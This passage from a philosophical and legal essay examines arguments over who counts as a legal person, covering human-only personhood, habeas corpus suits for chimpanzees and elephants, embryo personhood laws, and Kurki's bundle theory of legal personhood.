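The argument depends on a distinction between having a natural capacity and being able to use it now. Neither an infant nor a patient in a coma can reason now, but on this view both belong to a kind of being that develops reason unless something prevents it. Lee and George compare full moral status to mortality, which all animals share equally because they are animals, even though some are better camouflaged than others.

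They defend the first premise by criticising Singer, who gives equal weight to similar interests whoever has them. They argue that if a rat had a slightly worse toothache than a child, Singer would have to treat the rat first. They add that if richer interests counted for more, a creative genius would matter more than an average person, just as a person matters more than a baboon. They also argue that we value people themselves, not merely their valuable qualities. If a child were only a container for such qualities, it would be permissible to kill her to have two children later.

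In the toothache example, most of us would help the child first, but that may be because of our relationship to her, as with the mother and her own child. The killing example counts against the view that we should only maximise the total amount of some good. It does not refute the view that a girl's self-awareness is both why she matters and why nobody may replace her. Lee and George admit that this position is not self-contradictory, but consider theirs more natural and economical. Other philosophers try to keep people equal by setting a threshold of ability above which further ability adds nothing to status, but this does not help people who fall below it.

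Lee and George's case for rational nature, the third premise, begins with how people choose. We pursue some things, such as life, knowledge and friendship, for their own sake. Someone who sees an infant drowning in a shallow pool understands at once that the infant's life is also worth saving, so these things are good for anyone relevantly like the person pursuing them. Lee and George say the relevant likeness is being a rational agent, at least potentially, rather than sharing a race, sex or age. We can expect other rational agents, unlike the weather or a wolf, to respect our good, and consistency requires us to respect theirs.

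This explains why rational agents owe something to one another better than it explains why a being who will never be an agent is included. Lee and George would say that someone whose genes never coded for a brain capable of conceptual thought has a rational nature whose development a disability has blocked. McMahan argues that her limitation is part of her individual nature, rather than something that stops her from realising another nature she has.

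The disagreement is about what makes something part of a being's nature. Defenders of the kind-based view can point out that we think a person with a severe cognitive disability has suffered a misfortune, while nobody thinks a healthy dog is unfortunate because it cannot do algebra. So we seem to judge individuals by their kind. McMahan acknowledges that most people who consider the problem reason this way, but he rejects the idea that the normal range for a species determines how well or badly off an individual is. Even if he is wrong about misfortune, defenders still have to show that species also settles moral status, since a three-legged dog belongs to a four-legged kind without gaining any of the advantages of four legs.

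Lee and George would answer that moral status, unlike running speed, depends on what a being is, not on what it can do. That answer is consistent, but it rests on an Aristotelian theory of natures that many people do not share. Lee and George also say that human beings are disposed toward rational maturity both genetically and in "the non-material aspect of themselves". Accepting this does not require belief in God, but it probably requires believing that a human being is more than a living body.

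The argument also implies that embryos have full moral status, a conclusion that neither the Idaho nor the Utah statute adopts. It holds that a human being has full status for as long as he or she exists, and that an embryo is a human being. Lee and George accept the implication and conclude that abortion and research that destroys embryos violate a right to life. Legislators who want to rely on their argument without reaching that conclusion would have to deny that an embryo is already a human being.

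### A rational being that is not human

Lee and George hold that being human is enough for full moral status but is not "in any direct sense the criterion". They consider cases like the discovery of a species on another planet whose members write poetry, keep promises and argue about justice, and say that we would owe such beings full moral respect. They say the same of any other species on Earth that turned out to have a rational nature.

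So they draw the line around beings with a rational nature, which matches the human species only if no other species has such a nature. They think none does, because other animals show no sign of grasping general concepts or of thinking about themselves objectively. They contrast noticing that two shapes are similar, which animals can do, with understanding what makes something a triangle. This is partly a scientific claim, and scientists disagree about it. Cupp cites a 2008 article, co-written by the chimpanzee researcher Daniel Povinelli, that proposed a "profound discontinuity" between human and nonhuman minds, but he notes that it has both critics and supporters.

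If new research showed that some apes have a rational nature, Lee and George would have to grant full moral status to every member of those species, including infants and the brain-damaged. Utah's statute would still forbid courts to recognise any of them as persons. The kind-based argument is therefore a reason to protect every human being, but it does not support excluding a rational nonhuman for not being human. A defender of the statute could reply that legislators can amend it if needed. Until they did, it would deny legal standing to beings that, according to the argument, have the same moral status as humans.

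### Loyalty to one's own species

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended special concern for human beings without claiming that they have any superior property. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reconstructs Williams's lecture "The Human Prejudice" and defends it against critics. Williams denies that anything is important from the point of view of the universe. In his view, human ethics comes from human beings, and it matters to us whether a creature is one of us. Critics who would base status on rationality or sentience are also choosing properties that matter to human beings, so their choice is no better justified than choosing humanity itself. Williams concludes that we may continue to treat "it's a human being" as a reason to help.

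The obvious objection is that a racist could say the same about his own race. Williams answered that the two attitudes usually work differently. Racists either discriminate without giving reasons or offer false ones, such as claims about intelligence, while people who favour human beings seldom think they need a further reason. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu replies that this is a historical accident, since a racist could equally treat race as a basic reason. Grau responds that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they must. Grau's reading is fair to Williams, who conceded that the difference does not prove humanism to be free of prejudice. But it does not answer Savulescu's objection, because a racist who stopped giving false reasons would still not be justified.

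The loyalty view has somewhat better support from history. In *Decent Conduct toward Animals*, Stephen Clark recalls moralists who insisted that Native Americans and Black people were the reader's brothers and that apes were not. They appealed to common humanity to defeat narrower loyalties. This shows that loyalty to the species has done a great deal of good for human beings whom others wanted to exclude, though it does not show that the apes had no claim of their own.

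Williams also imagined visitors from space who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed us. He suspected that people who base moral status on higher abilities would have to side with the visitors, whereas someone loyal to humanity could resist. But loyalty to humanity is not the only reason to resist. Creatures who want to live may defend themselves against killers, even more intelligent ones, and a philosopher who thinks that all rational beings have a right to life could condemn the invasion whatever the victims' species.

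But if loyalty to one's own species is a good reason for us to favour humans, it is an equally good reason for the visitors to favour their own kind. Loyalty therefore explains why someone may be partial, as a parent may be to her own child, but it does not show that those she favours have a higher moral status. Williams would probably agree, since he claimed only that human beings matter more *to us*. His argument could justify legislators in putting their constituents' interests ahead of a river's, but not the belief, held by some supporters of Utah's bill, that human beings rank above everything else in nature.

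*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the lecture, points out that people who deny that humans are more important are also judging from a human point of view. The absence of a cosmic viewpoint therefore favours neither side, and both still have to decide how much an animal's suffering should count.

### Kittay on disability

Kittay's argument is also about relationships, but it starts from the family. McMahan claims that moral personhood depends only on a being's own psychological capacities. Kittay replies that someone's place in human relationships can count as well. A profoundly disabled woman is somebody's daughter, and people who treat her as less than a person fail to recognise what she is to those who love and care for her. Every human being is some mother's child, so this view includes all of them.

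Relationships of care plainly create duties, but it is less clear that they can give every human being the same status, including an infant whose parents have died or abandoned her. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* argues that neither Kittay's theory nor McMahan's is enough on its own to protect infants who have no family to support them, and that their protection actually rests on deeply held convictions. Kittay could reply that an orphan is still some mother's child. But a calf also has a mother, so Kittay would have to explain why human parenthood matters in a way that a cow's does not.

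Kittay's best argument may be about method. It starts from the conviction that it would be terribly wrong to perform a painful and dangerous experiment on a man who cannot consent and could not benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among the philosophers who deny that any argument should persuade us to give up this conviction. McMahan thinks that even convictions this firm must face scrutiny, especially if they conflict with others. Singer gives them no special authority. Kittay's position seems strong, because most people are much surer that the experiment is wrong than of any theory of moral status. If a theory implies that the experiment is not wrong, that is a good reason to doubt the theory.

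But the conviction is about what we owe the man. Someone can be completely certain of it and also think it wrong to perform the same experiment on a chimpanzee.

Disabled people and their families have another reason to resist the comparison. The philosopher Alice Crary describes how people in Europe and the English-speaking world have urged the subordination, abuse and killing of cognitively disabled people by comparing them to animals. That history is a reason to distrust anyone who uses the comparison to justify giving disabled people less. It is a weaker reason to distrust someone who uses the comparison to demand more for animals, although the language may do harm whatever the speaker intends.

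### Cupp's human community

Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University, makes an argument designed for courts. The New York judges who refused to free a chimpanzee in 2014 largely followed an earlier article of his. Cupp starts with the social contract, the idea that people form a society by accepting duties in exchange for the protection of their rights. He argues that humans are the only known species whose members can normally take part in such a system. People who cannot take part still belong to the community as the parents, children, siblings and spouses of those who can. He concludes that legal persons are human beings and the organizations that represent them.

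Corporations qualify because human beings create them to exercise the rights and duties of their human stakeholders. This defends the exception for corporations better than Nichols did in Idaho. Cupp ties personhood to a community whose members can normally bear duties, rather than requiring each person to bear them. This makes sense of the New York decision, which otherwise seems to exclude infants.

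But why should the relevant community be a species? Dogs have lived in human families for thousands of years, and many people feel closer to a pet than to a stranger on another continent. Cupp quotes the philosopher Carl Cohen, who held that the concept of a right is "essentially human" and that the crucial difference between humans and animals is one of kind. Like the kind-based argument, this leaves open why an individual's status should depend on what is normal for others. Like Lee and George, Cupp leaves room for a rational nonhuman by limiting his claim to the beings "of which we are presently aware".

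A contract can also benefit people who are not parties to it. A man who buys life insurance can name his infant son as the beneficiary, although the boy has agreed to nothing. Similarly, a community of responsible human beings could decide to give chimpanzees an enforceable right to decent living conditions. Cupp's argument may show that courts need not grant this right in the name of equality, but it gives legislators no reason to forbid it.

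Cupp also fears that if judges made chimpanzees persons because of their intelligence, people would gradually come to think that personhood is earned by being intelligent. Over several generations, society might come to see the least intelligent human beings more as it now sees animals. He contrasts this with how courts treat disabled people today. In a 1992 Massachusetts case, a guardian argued that resuscitating Beth, an infant in an irreversible coma, could not offend her dignity because she had no cognitive ability. The state's highest court replied that incompetent people are entitled to the same respect and dignity as competent ones.

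Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar who admired the campaign for chimpanzees, raised a similar worry in 2001. He warned against saying that infants and comatose patients have rights only if others choose to grant them, because someone would then have to decide about people three-quarters of the way to that condition. He called the possibilities "genocidal and horrific". Steven Wise, the Nonhuman Rights Project's founder, answered that practical autonomy (roughly, the ability to want things and to act on purpose to get them) was "a sufficient, not a necessary, condition for legal rights". A chimpanzee could therefore have rights because of its autonomy, even though a comatose infant had them for some other reason.

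Cupp objects that Wise also denied that being human is enough for rights, and says he could not find the other reason explained in the group's briefs. If it is dignity, he asks, why would only humans and intelligent animals have it? The complaint is fair to make about Wise, but it does not apply to someone who holds that being human is one sufficient ground for legal rights, so that no human has to pass a test, and that autonomy is another.

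The fear of a gradual change in attitudes is harder to assess, because it is a prediction about how people will think several generations from now. It is most plausible when a judge gives intelligence as *the* reason for personhood. A statute that gave elephants a right not to live in small cages, and did not mention intelligence, would do much less to encourage anyone who wanted to rank human beings.

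### A line that is hard to move

One can defend the human-only line as a rule even without a complete theory of why human beings matter. Officials can nearly always tell whether someone is human without testing them. A rationality test would require officials to choose the questions and the passing mark, and a hostile government could set the mark to exclude people it disliked. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Cupp cites, made a similar case for a "bright line" between animals and human beings. He warned that without one, we might end up treating humans as badly as we now treat animals, instead of treating animals better.

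An ability test might also cover far more animals than intended. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued that any animal needs some sense of self just to hunt or flee. If that is enough for autonomy, a principle first applied to chimpanzees would soon cover cattle too. Cupp adds that many advocates would next ask for personhood based on the capacity to suffer, which could produce billions of potential plaintiffs.

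These are good reasons to avoid making anyone's rights depend on a test of ability, but a clear line can also include some nonhumans. "All human beings and all great apes are persons" is about as easy to apply as "all human beings are persons", and it protects every human being just as well. The danger Posner described comes from removing the guarantee for humans, not from adding a second category. Idaho and Utah excluded nonhumans from personhood without guaranteeing it to all humans. A legislator worried mainly about disabled people would have more reason to write that guarantee into law.

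A line around all human beings is also less secure than it looks. Chief Justice Taney treated Amy as property without denying that she was human. The line is also unclear at the beginning of life, where people who agree that all human beings have full status disagree bitterly about embryos.

### From every human being to human beings alone

Reasons for thinking that every human being has full moral status show that being human is sufficient for that status, but it does not follow that being human is necessary. Similarly, being born in the United States is normally enough to make someone a citizen, but immigrants can become citizens too. To defend a human-only line, someone must add that nothing else gives any other being full status. Lee and George can add this only as a claim about which species happen to have a rational nature, and Cupp only as a claim about the beings we know of so far.

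The all-or-nothing view requires another step, because a being without full moral status may still have some. For example, a being can matter enough to make it wrong to torment it for fun, but not enough to make it wrong to kill it for food. Most of the defenders discussed here accept something like this. Lee and George say that we should take account of animals' pleasures and pains, and that it is wrong to kill or injure an animal wantonly, though it can be right to do so for a good reason. They agree with Singer that animals deserve varying degrees of consideration, but they deny that animals have rights in the full sense. So they treat *full* status as all-or-nothing while allowing that beings without it matter too.

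Williams thought that humans were already disposed to care about other animals and had reason to extend that concern. Grau, who defends Williams, finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing" and allows that an animal could in some circumstances have a status equal to a human's, or even higher. Cupp wants stronger animal-welfare laws and rejects the idea that animals are "mere things". He welcomes the spread of felony penalties for serious cruelty from six states in 1990 to every state by 2014. He prefers to speak of human responsibility, but one of his reasons for protecting animals is that they can suffer, which suggests that he thinks they matter for their own sake.

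Kant, who denied that animals have any moral status, is a better example of someone who held the all-or-nothing view. But he based full status on rationality, and he was willing to suppose that some rational beings lived on other planets.

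## The case for keeping the category whole and moving the line

Many advocates for captive chimpanzees and elephants accept the sponsors' division of the world into persons and things and want only to move the boundary. They think no being can have rights while the law treats it as a thing. But they ask for only one or two rights, so they reject the claim that all the rights of personhood come as a package.

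### From autonomy to liberty

Steven Wise, who died in 2024, built the Nonhuman Rights Project around this division. Barbara Jaffe, a New York trial judge, quoted the group's aim in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* (2015): to move at least some animals from "mere 'things,'" which cannot have legal rights, to "persons". She was deciding the case of Hercules and Leo, two young chimpanzees whom Stony Brook University used in research on how primates move. The argument on their behalf went roughly as follows:

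1. A being that can direct its own life has a right to bodily liberty.
2. Chimpanzees can direct their own lives.
3. So chimpanzees have a right to bodily liberty.
4. Only a legal person can have such a right.
5. So chimpanzees are legal persons, at least for the purpose of enforcing it.

Nine experts gave evidence for the second premise, saying that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, learn sign language, play imaginary games and become depressed when a chimpanzee they live with dies. Personhood comes last in the argument. The group asked the court to treat the chimpanzees as persons only for the purpose of habeas corpus, just as courts treat corporations as persons for other purposes.

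The first premise is less secure. Jaffe observed that courts had not treated autonomy as a basis for rights, and an infant's right to liberty cannot depend on it. Wise could reply, as he did to Laurence Tribe, that autonomy is one sufficient basis among others. But autonomy also comes in degrees. In his 2002 book *Drawing the Line*, Wise scored animals on a scale from 0 to 1 and argued for liberty rights above a cut-off. The law often uses cut-offs, such as the voting age. However, a seventeen-year-old who is too young to vote still has most other rights, while on a strict two-category view an animal just below Wise's cut-off would remain a thing.

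### Why Francione allows only two categories

Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, also keeps the two categories but thinks that sentience is enough to make a being a person. He begins with the fact that most people say they believe it is wrong to make animals suffer unnecessarily. If it is wrong, animals' interests matter, and Francione, like Singer, thinks that similar interests deserve equal consideration. But he argues that nobody can give equal consideration to property. When a farmer's interests conflict with his cow's, the law compares an owner's rights with the interests of something he owns, and the owner almost always wins. "Unnecessary" suffering then means suffering that serves no purpose in the farmer's business. Francione concludes that every sentient being needs at least one right, the right not to be property, and he calls any being with that right a person.

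Francione argues against a third category by analogy with slavery. American slave states had laws requiring owners to treat enslaved people humanely, so in theory enslaved people were more than things but less than free persons. In practice, their owners' interests prevailed. He thinks the same will happen to any animal that the law makes a "quasi-person" while someone still owns it.

Francione is right that welfare laws permit a great deal. The Nonhuman Rights Project did not claim that Stony Brook had broken any law by keeping Hercules and Leo for experiments. Slavery is weaker evidence against any intermediate status, because it shows only what happened when the law protected people while letting others own them. Legislators could take some animals out of ownership and protect them without calling them persons. He would say that those animals would be persons, since they would have the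 one right he cares about. But then his claim that no third category can exist is partly a matter of definition.

Francione's line would also change far more than Wise's. Freeing captive chimpanzees would affect some zoos, laboratories and private owners, while ending the ownership of sentient animals would end livestock farming, as Idaho's agriculture industry feared.

### The chimpanzee cases

Wise's group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, began in December 2013 by filing three nearly identical lawsuits in New York on behalf of four chimpanzees. One was Tommy, who lived in a shed on a trailer sales lot. In his case, *Lavery* (2014), an appeals court held that a chimpanzee could not be a person because it could not bear duties. The group took this to mean that a being without duties could not be a person for any purpose.

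The group replied that courts had granted habeas corpus to slaves and foreigners, who were not parties to the "social contract" on which the court relied. It added that it sought an immunity for Tommy, not a claim-right. In Hohfeld's terms, an immunity prevents others from changing someone's legal position, as when the law makes it impossible to sell a free man into slavery. The group said that one can have an immunity without being capable of duties. That seems correct, but the argument doesn't need the distinction, because infants have claim-rights even though they cannot bear duties.

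In Hercules and Leo's 2015 case, Jaffe wrote that for the purpose of establishing rights, the law sorts entities in a "simple, binary, 'all-or-nothing' fashion". She also wrote that animals have rights to be free from abuse and to live in humane conditions, although on her own account things should not have rights. She described a court that decided who would keep a cat by asking what was best for everyone, including the cat, and she quoted a 1979 decision that placed a pet "somewhere in between a person and a piece of personal property". People sometimes cite her opinion as proof that the law has no middle ground, but it supports Wise's description of the official categories better than it supports the idea that judges always follow them.

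Jaffe dismissed the petition because she considered herself bound by *Lavery*. She did not accept the analogy between the chimpanzees and the women and enslaved people once treated as property, but she rejected the university's warning about a flood of lawsuits. She wrote that efforts to extend legal rights to chimpanzees might someday succeed.

In 2017 another New York appeals court ruled against Tommy and a chimpanzee named Kiko. It answered the objection about infants and comatose people by saying that they "are still human beings, members of the human community". The state's highest court declined to hear an appeal. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that decision on procedural grounds, but wrote separately in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery* (2018) to criticise the appeals court's reasoning. He argued that if infants can use habeas corpus, a chimpanzee cannot be excluded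 for being unable to bear duties, and the only reason left is its species.

Fahey would have asked whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty, rather than whether it fits the definition of a person. He thought courts should not treat the question of liberty as "a simple either/or proposition". He concluded that a chimpanzee is arguably not a person but is certainly not merely a thing. His approach gives Wise's clients a chance of winning but abandons Wise's two categories, person and thing.

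At one point, though, Fahey relied on those categories himself. He wrote that denying a chimpanzee a right to liberty means regarding it as a resource with no independent worth. This does not follow, because a chimpanzee could matter for its own sake without having a right to leave a well-run zoo.

### Happy the elephant

The same court finally ruled on the merits in the case of Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant because the two were hostile to each other. The judges refused, by five votes to two, to consider transferring her to a sanctuary. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that this was irrelevant, since habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans".

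This accurately describes past cases, but the group was asking the court to extend the law, as judges had done with habeas corpus before. Russell and Mann's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2022) reports that Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent gave many examples of judges who used the writ to free women, children and enslaved people before the law fully recognised their liberty. The majority called the comparison "odious". Justia's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) answered that thoughtful people understand the point, and noted that Wilson is African American and that the other dissenter, Jenny Rivera, is a woman. A better answer is that the comparison is between judges, not between elephants and slaves. It shows that the absence of a precedent did not stop earlier courts, but not that an elephant has the same claim to liberty as the people they freed.

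DiFiore repeated the argument about duties in Cupp's preferred form, which compares species instead of individuals. Humans have the capacity to accept legal duties, she wrote, and other animals have it neither "individually nor collectively". She said corporations differ because human beings act through them and because they bear duties. Corporations also cannot use habeas corpus, since nobody can hold a company in custody. This last point helps Happy's lawyers, because if a corporation can be a person without the right to habeas corpus, an elephant could be a person without the other rights.

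The majority worried more about other animals gaining rights than about Happy gaining more of them. It predicted that a ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", because farmers, researchers, police forces and pet owners would have to defend themselves in court. Happy's lawyers said they wanted one right for one elephant, but a court has to give a reason for its decision, and if the reason is autonomy, lawyers for other autonomous animals can use it. In a later case, the group that had represented Happy conceded that it was not suggesting people could no longer keep very smart dogs as pets, but it would still need to explain why a smart dog's autonomy counts for less than an elephant's.

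The majority also objected that Happy's lawyers wanted to move her from one confinement to another, whereas habeas corpus leads to release. Justia calls this plainly false, because courts often grant the writ without freeing anyone. A prisoner on death row can use it to challenge his sentence, even though he will stay in prison if he wins. Fahey had made a similar point about transfers between different kinds of institution. The objection therefore looks weak procedurally, but it suggests that the right at stake was closer to a right to decent conditions than to a right to liberty, since Happy would have stayed in captivity for life either way.

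The two dissenters made somewhat different arguments. Rivera, much like Wise, argued that if human beings without full rights and responsibilities could use the writ, so could any other autonomous being. Wilson asked, in a passage Reason quotes, whether an elephant's detention could ever be "so cruel, so antithetical to the essence of an elephant" that the writ should be available. He wanted judges to weigh the value of confining Happy, to her and to everyone else, against the value of releasing her. According to a critical article in National Review, he acknowledged that Happy is not a person. Like Fahey, he thought the right did not depend on the category.

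DiFiore objected that Wilson's test would leave each case to a judge's opinion of where an animal would be better off, when a habeas court decides only whether a confinement is legal. This is a fair criticism of the test as a rule for lower courts, but a less convincing reason to deny Happy a hearing, because a court could start with the worst cases of confinement and develop a standard from them.

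### Five elephants in Colorado

The Nonhuman Rights Project lost again in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), when six justices of the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously refused to apply habeas corpus to five elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. The trial judge had accepted, for the sake of argument, that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. The Supreme Court decided the case on the meaning of "person". Colorado's habeas corpus statute applies to "any person", and the justices concluded that the legislature meant human beings.

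The justices cited dictionaries and the state code's general definition of "person", which lists individuals, corporations, governments, trusts and any "other legal entity". That is an odd basis for limiting the word to humans, since most of the list is not human. The justices may have reasoned that only an individual can be imprisoned, and that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. Their better argument was that legislators who wanted such a large change would have said so explicitly.

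The justices also rejected Wise's premise about autonomy. They wrote that habeas protections "flow from the status of being a person", not from passing a test of ability. Wise had argued the reverse, from a right to a status. The court's approach is the usual way to interpret a statute, but it doesn't settle whom the law should treat as persons, which the justices said was a question for legislators.

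### Animals that resemble us

Maneesha Deckha, a law professor at the University of Victoria who filed her own brief in the Colorado case, wants the law to stop treating animals as property, but she argues that personhood is the wrong replacement. Lawyers modelled the legal person on an idealised human who is rational, independent and in control of his own life. That ideal has often worked against women, colonised peoples and disabled people, and an animal can meet it only by resembling us. Deckha proposes a different status, "beingness", which would depend on an animal's body, relationships and vulnerability instead of its intelligence.

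The evidence in the habeas cases supports her description. Wise's experts testified about chimpanzees' sign language, responses to mirrors and sense of humour, and his lawyers told Jaffe that chimpanzees share almost 99 percent of their DNA with humans. A lawyer for a hen could offer much less evidence of this kind, although a hen in a crowded cage may suffer badly. Jaffe quoted the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, who pointed out that arguments from similarity work only if the shared characteristics are relevant to having rights. Shared DNA may not meet that test, since it is not obviously relevant to anything that matters to a chimpanzee.

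Wise could defend his choice as strategy, since judges are more likely to sympathise with a chimpanzee than with a hen, and a victory for one animal makes the next case easier to imagine. But a precedent based on intelligence would do little to help hens, and opponents could even cite it against them.

Deckha's objection has less force against Francione, who requires only sentience. It also seems to apply more to the arguments for personhood than to the category itself. Ships, companies and Hindu idols have been legal persons somewhere without resembling a rational adult. Deckha could answer that judges still picture a human being when a lawyer asks them to recognise a new person, as the "because they are humans" passage in Happy's case suggests. Francione would predict that beingness will become another kind of property with better treatment. Whether he is right depends on whether legislators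 who create the new status also abolish ownership, as Deckha wants.

### Moving the line to fertilisation

Campaigners for embryos also want to extend personhood, but to earlier stages of human life instead of other species. In the 1972 case *Byrn*, the law professor Robert Byrn sued on behalf of fetuses and lost. New York's highest court held that legal personality is a question of policy, not biology. Because the ruling meant that a human organism might not be a legal person, Wise's group relied on it in the hope that a nonhuman could be one.

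Idaho and Utah have extended some legal protection to embryos while excluding animals and machines from personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, by the Seattle University law professor Sital Kalantry (2025), compares the two sets of laws. Idaho's abortion statute defines an unborn child as an organism of the species *Homo sapiens* from fertilisation until birth, and its murder statute covers embryos. Utah's homicide law also covers an unborn child "at any stage of its development". These laws give embryos one important protection but not every right of a person. Idaho legislators have proposed a bill that would go further.

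Kalantry concludes that both states use a genetic test, under which all genetic human beings are persons and nothing else is. When she asked Walt Brooks, the sponsor of Utah's bill, about AI, he said it might develop human-like features but that "basic principles suggest they are not people". He said of embryos that "pre-birth entities are persons". Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's bill, told her that natural rights come from "the Creator—not algorithms", so a genetic test fits what the two states did better than it fits Nichols's reason. Human genes alone also can't be enough to make something a person, since a living skin cell has a full set of them. Idaho's abortion law avoids that problem by requiring a whole organism.

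Kalantry mainly objects that the test cannot explain why corporations are persons. A legislator could reply, much as Cupp does, that corporations are persons because they are useful to human beings. Kalantry herself prefers a framework by the legal scholar Jessica Berg, which makes a similar distinction. Berg defines a natural person as a human being who has been born alive. Other entities can become "juridical" persons if they have morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or if recognising them would benefit people and society.

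The reply makes the two states' laws consistent, but a legislator who accepts usefulness as a reason for personhood then needs an argument for ruling out every lake and every machine in advance. Kalantry argues against personhood for AI on the grounds that it has no morally relevant interests at present and that, if it were a person, its developers might escape liability for the harm it caused. She agrees with the two states about AI but disagrees with their reasons.

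She also argues that people who favour embryos because of their potential should favour AI too, since some people predict it will acquire human characteristics. Defenders of embryos can reasonably answer that the embryo is already a person whose abilities have yet to develop. *The Jurisprudence of Proclamation* (Duan, 2026) calls this the "substance view", and it resembles Lee and George's argument. A chatbot is different because it does not grow into its successors. Engineers build them, and the old system stays as it was or disappears.

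The answer defeats the comparison with today's AI, but it does not prove that embryos are persons. Someone who thinks moral status requires sentience will say that an embryo has never felt anything and so has no interests that anyone could harm.

Even if everyone agreed to count embryos as persons, they would still have to decide what follows. *What Personhood Means*, a review of the historian Mary Ziegler's book on the movement, reports that campaigners have never agreed about which rights an embryo would have, or whether personhood would mean prosecuting women who have abortions. The review argues that constitutional personhood alone would change little, because the Fourteenth Amendment restrains state governments and does not generally require them to protect one private person from another. A campaigner could respond that a state denies unborn persons equal protection if it punishes killing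 born persons but permits killing unborn ones. According to the review, this argument would probably fail because the Supreme Court now interprets equal protection narrowly.

Alabama shows how quickly the rights that come with personhood can be separated. In February 2024 the state's supreme court held that frozen embryos are children under an 1872 law that lets parents sue over a child's wrongful death. Major fertility clinics stopped treatment because they feared ruinous lawsuits. Within weeks the legislature gave providers immunity for damaging or destroying embryos during fertility treatment. Duan calls the result "asymmetrical personhood" because an embryo has one symbolic right and no others, and she argues that its purpose is to limit women's freedom.

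But having only one right is not in itself a defect. Wise wanted exactly that for Tommy, and Francione wants it for every sentient animal. If Duan's objection succeeds, it is because of how this particular right affects women, not because the embryo lacks a person's other rights.

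## The case for dividing personhood into separate rights and duties

Advocates who want a single right for an animal, as Steven Wise did for Tommy, usually have to argue that the animal is a person. Judges then worry about everything else a person might claim. Visa Kurki's *bundle theory* avoids this problem by defining a legal person as an entity with many particular rights, duties and powers, called the incidents of personhood. No single incident is necessary or sufficient. A court or legislature can therefore ask whether an elephant should be able to sue without first deciding whether elephants belong in the same category as human beings.

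Kurki compares personhood to ownership, which many lawyers also regard as a bundle. The owner of a house can normally live in it, rent it out, sell it and leave it to her children. She can't live there while a tenant has it, and she may not be allowed to demolish it if it is a historic building, but she still owns it.

### What is in the bundle

An entity can have the *passive* incidents of personhood without being able to do anything. Kurki's example is an infant named Mari. The law protects Mari's life, liberty and body. She can own property, other people can make contracts in her name, and nobody can own her. If someone injures her, the law recognises the harm as hers, and her representative can sue on her behalf. If the injury is serious enough, she is also the victim of a crime.

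The *active* incidents require some understanding of what the law demands. Kurki's example is Solveig, an adult who runs her own affairs. She has legal competences, such as the power to sign a contract or start a lawsuit without a representative. She is also legally responsible, so a court can convict her of a crime or order her to pay for damage she causes. Mari has neither competences nor responsibility, but she has all the passive incidents, which Kurki thinks is enough to make her a person.

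This solves the dilemma about dogs and infants that the orthodox view creates. A dog may have a legal right not to be beaten, but it has too few of the other incidents of personhood to be a person. An infant has enough of them to be a person, even if her protections are not strictly rights, as will theorists believe. Kurki invites will theorists to call those protections something else.

Kurki also keeps the orthodox definition, but uses it for what he calls a *legal subject*, which is anything with legal rights or duties. Something can be a legal subject in one area of law and not in another. He finds that Finnish criminal law, for example, protects the interests of four kinds of entity: human beings, organisations such as companies, foetuses and animals. Animals are therefore subjects of Finnish criminal law, although they cannot be parties to a contract.

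Kurki also rejects the idea that everything must be either a person or a thing. In medieval England and Sweden, an outlaw lost his legal rights, but nobody could own him. Kurki defines a legal thing as something that can be property, so on his account the outlaw was neither a person nor a thing. One could keep the two categories by defining a thing as whatever is not a person. The outlaw would then be a thing, but we could not tell from that whether anyone could buy or sell him.

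The theory's main weakness is that it gives no exact boundary. Kurki concedes that no set number of incidents makes an entity a person, and that asking whether something is a person may sometimes be the wrong question. The orthodox view is much easier to state. Another legal scholar, Raffael Fasel, has suggested keeping its simplicity by defining a person as a holder of *fundamental* rights. This would exclude dogs and include infants. It works less well for corporations. Nobody doubts that they are legal persons, but Kurki notes that fundamental-rights law in Europe typically does not cover them.

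Another objection is that once lawyers have listed all the incidents, the word "person" is no longer needed. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, complains that Kurki leaves out what we need the concept of legal personhood for. One answer is that it lets legislators write "any person may appeal" instead of listing adults, children and companies. But a judge who applies that statute to an unusual case still has to decide whether the entity is a person, yes or no. The bundle theorist can reply that the answer may be yes under one statute and no under another.

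The incidents also depend on one another more than the word "bundle" suggests. Kurki points out that an AI system could not pay compensation for damage unless it could also own property and take part in transactions. Similarly, owning property is worth little to someone who cannot go to court when others take it. This partly supports the package claim, since legislators who grant one right may have to grant two or three more to make it useful. But a company can own land and sue trespassers without being able to vote or marry, so these small packages fall short of the full set of human rights.

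### Six cases

The table below applies the theory to six kinds of entity. Its entries are simplified because the law varies by place. The example pet lives in Utah, where someone has left money in trust for its care, and the example river is the Whanganui in New Zealand.

| Entity | Life, liberty and body protected | Can own property | Cannot be property | Can sue | Can make contracts | Can be liable | What the all-or-nothing view must say |
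|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult of sound mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A person |
| Infant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through a representative | Only through a representative | Mostly no | A person, although she lacks some powers and duties |
| Corporation | Has no body | Yes | Disputed, since people own its shares | Yes | Through its officers | Yes | A person by exception, or a nonperson with rights |
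| Pet with a trust | Partly, by cruelty laws | Arguably, through the trust | No | Generally no | No | No | A thing whose protections are not really its own |
| Whanganui River | Has no body, but officials must consider its status | Yes, including parts of its bed | Partly, since some private rights remain | Through its representatives | Through its representatives | Through its representatives | A person, although it lacks many human rights |
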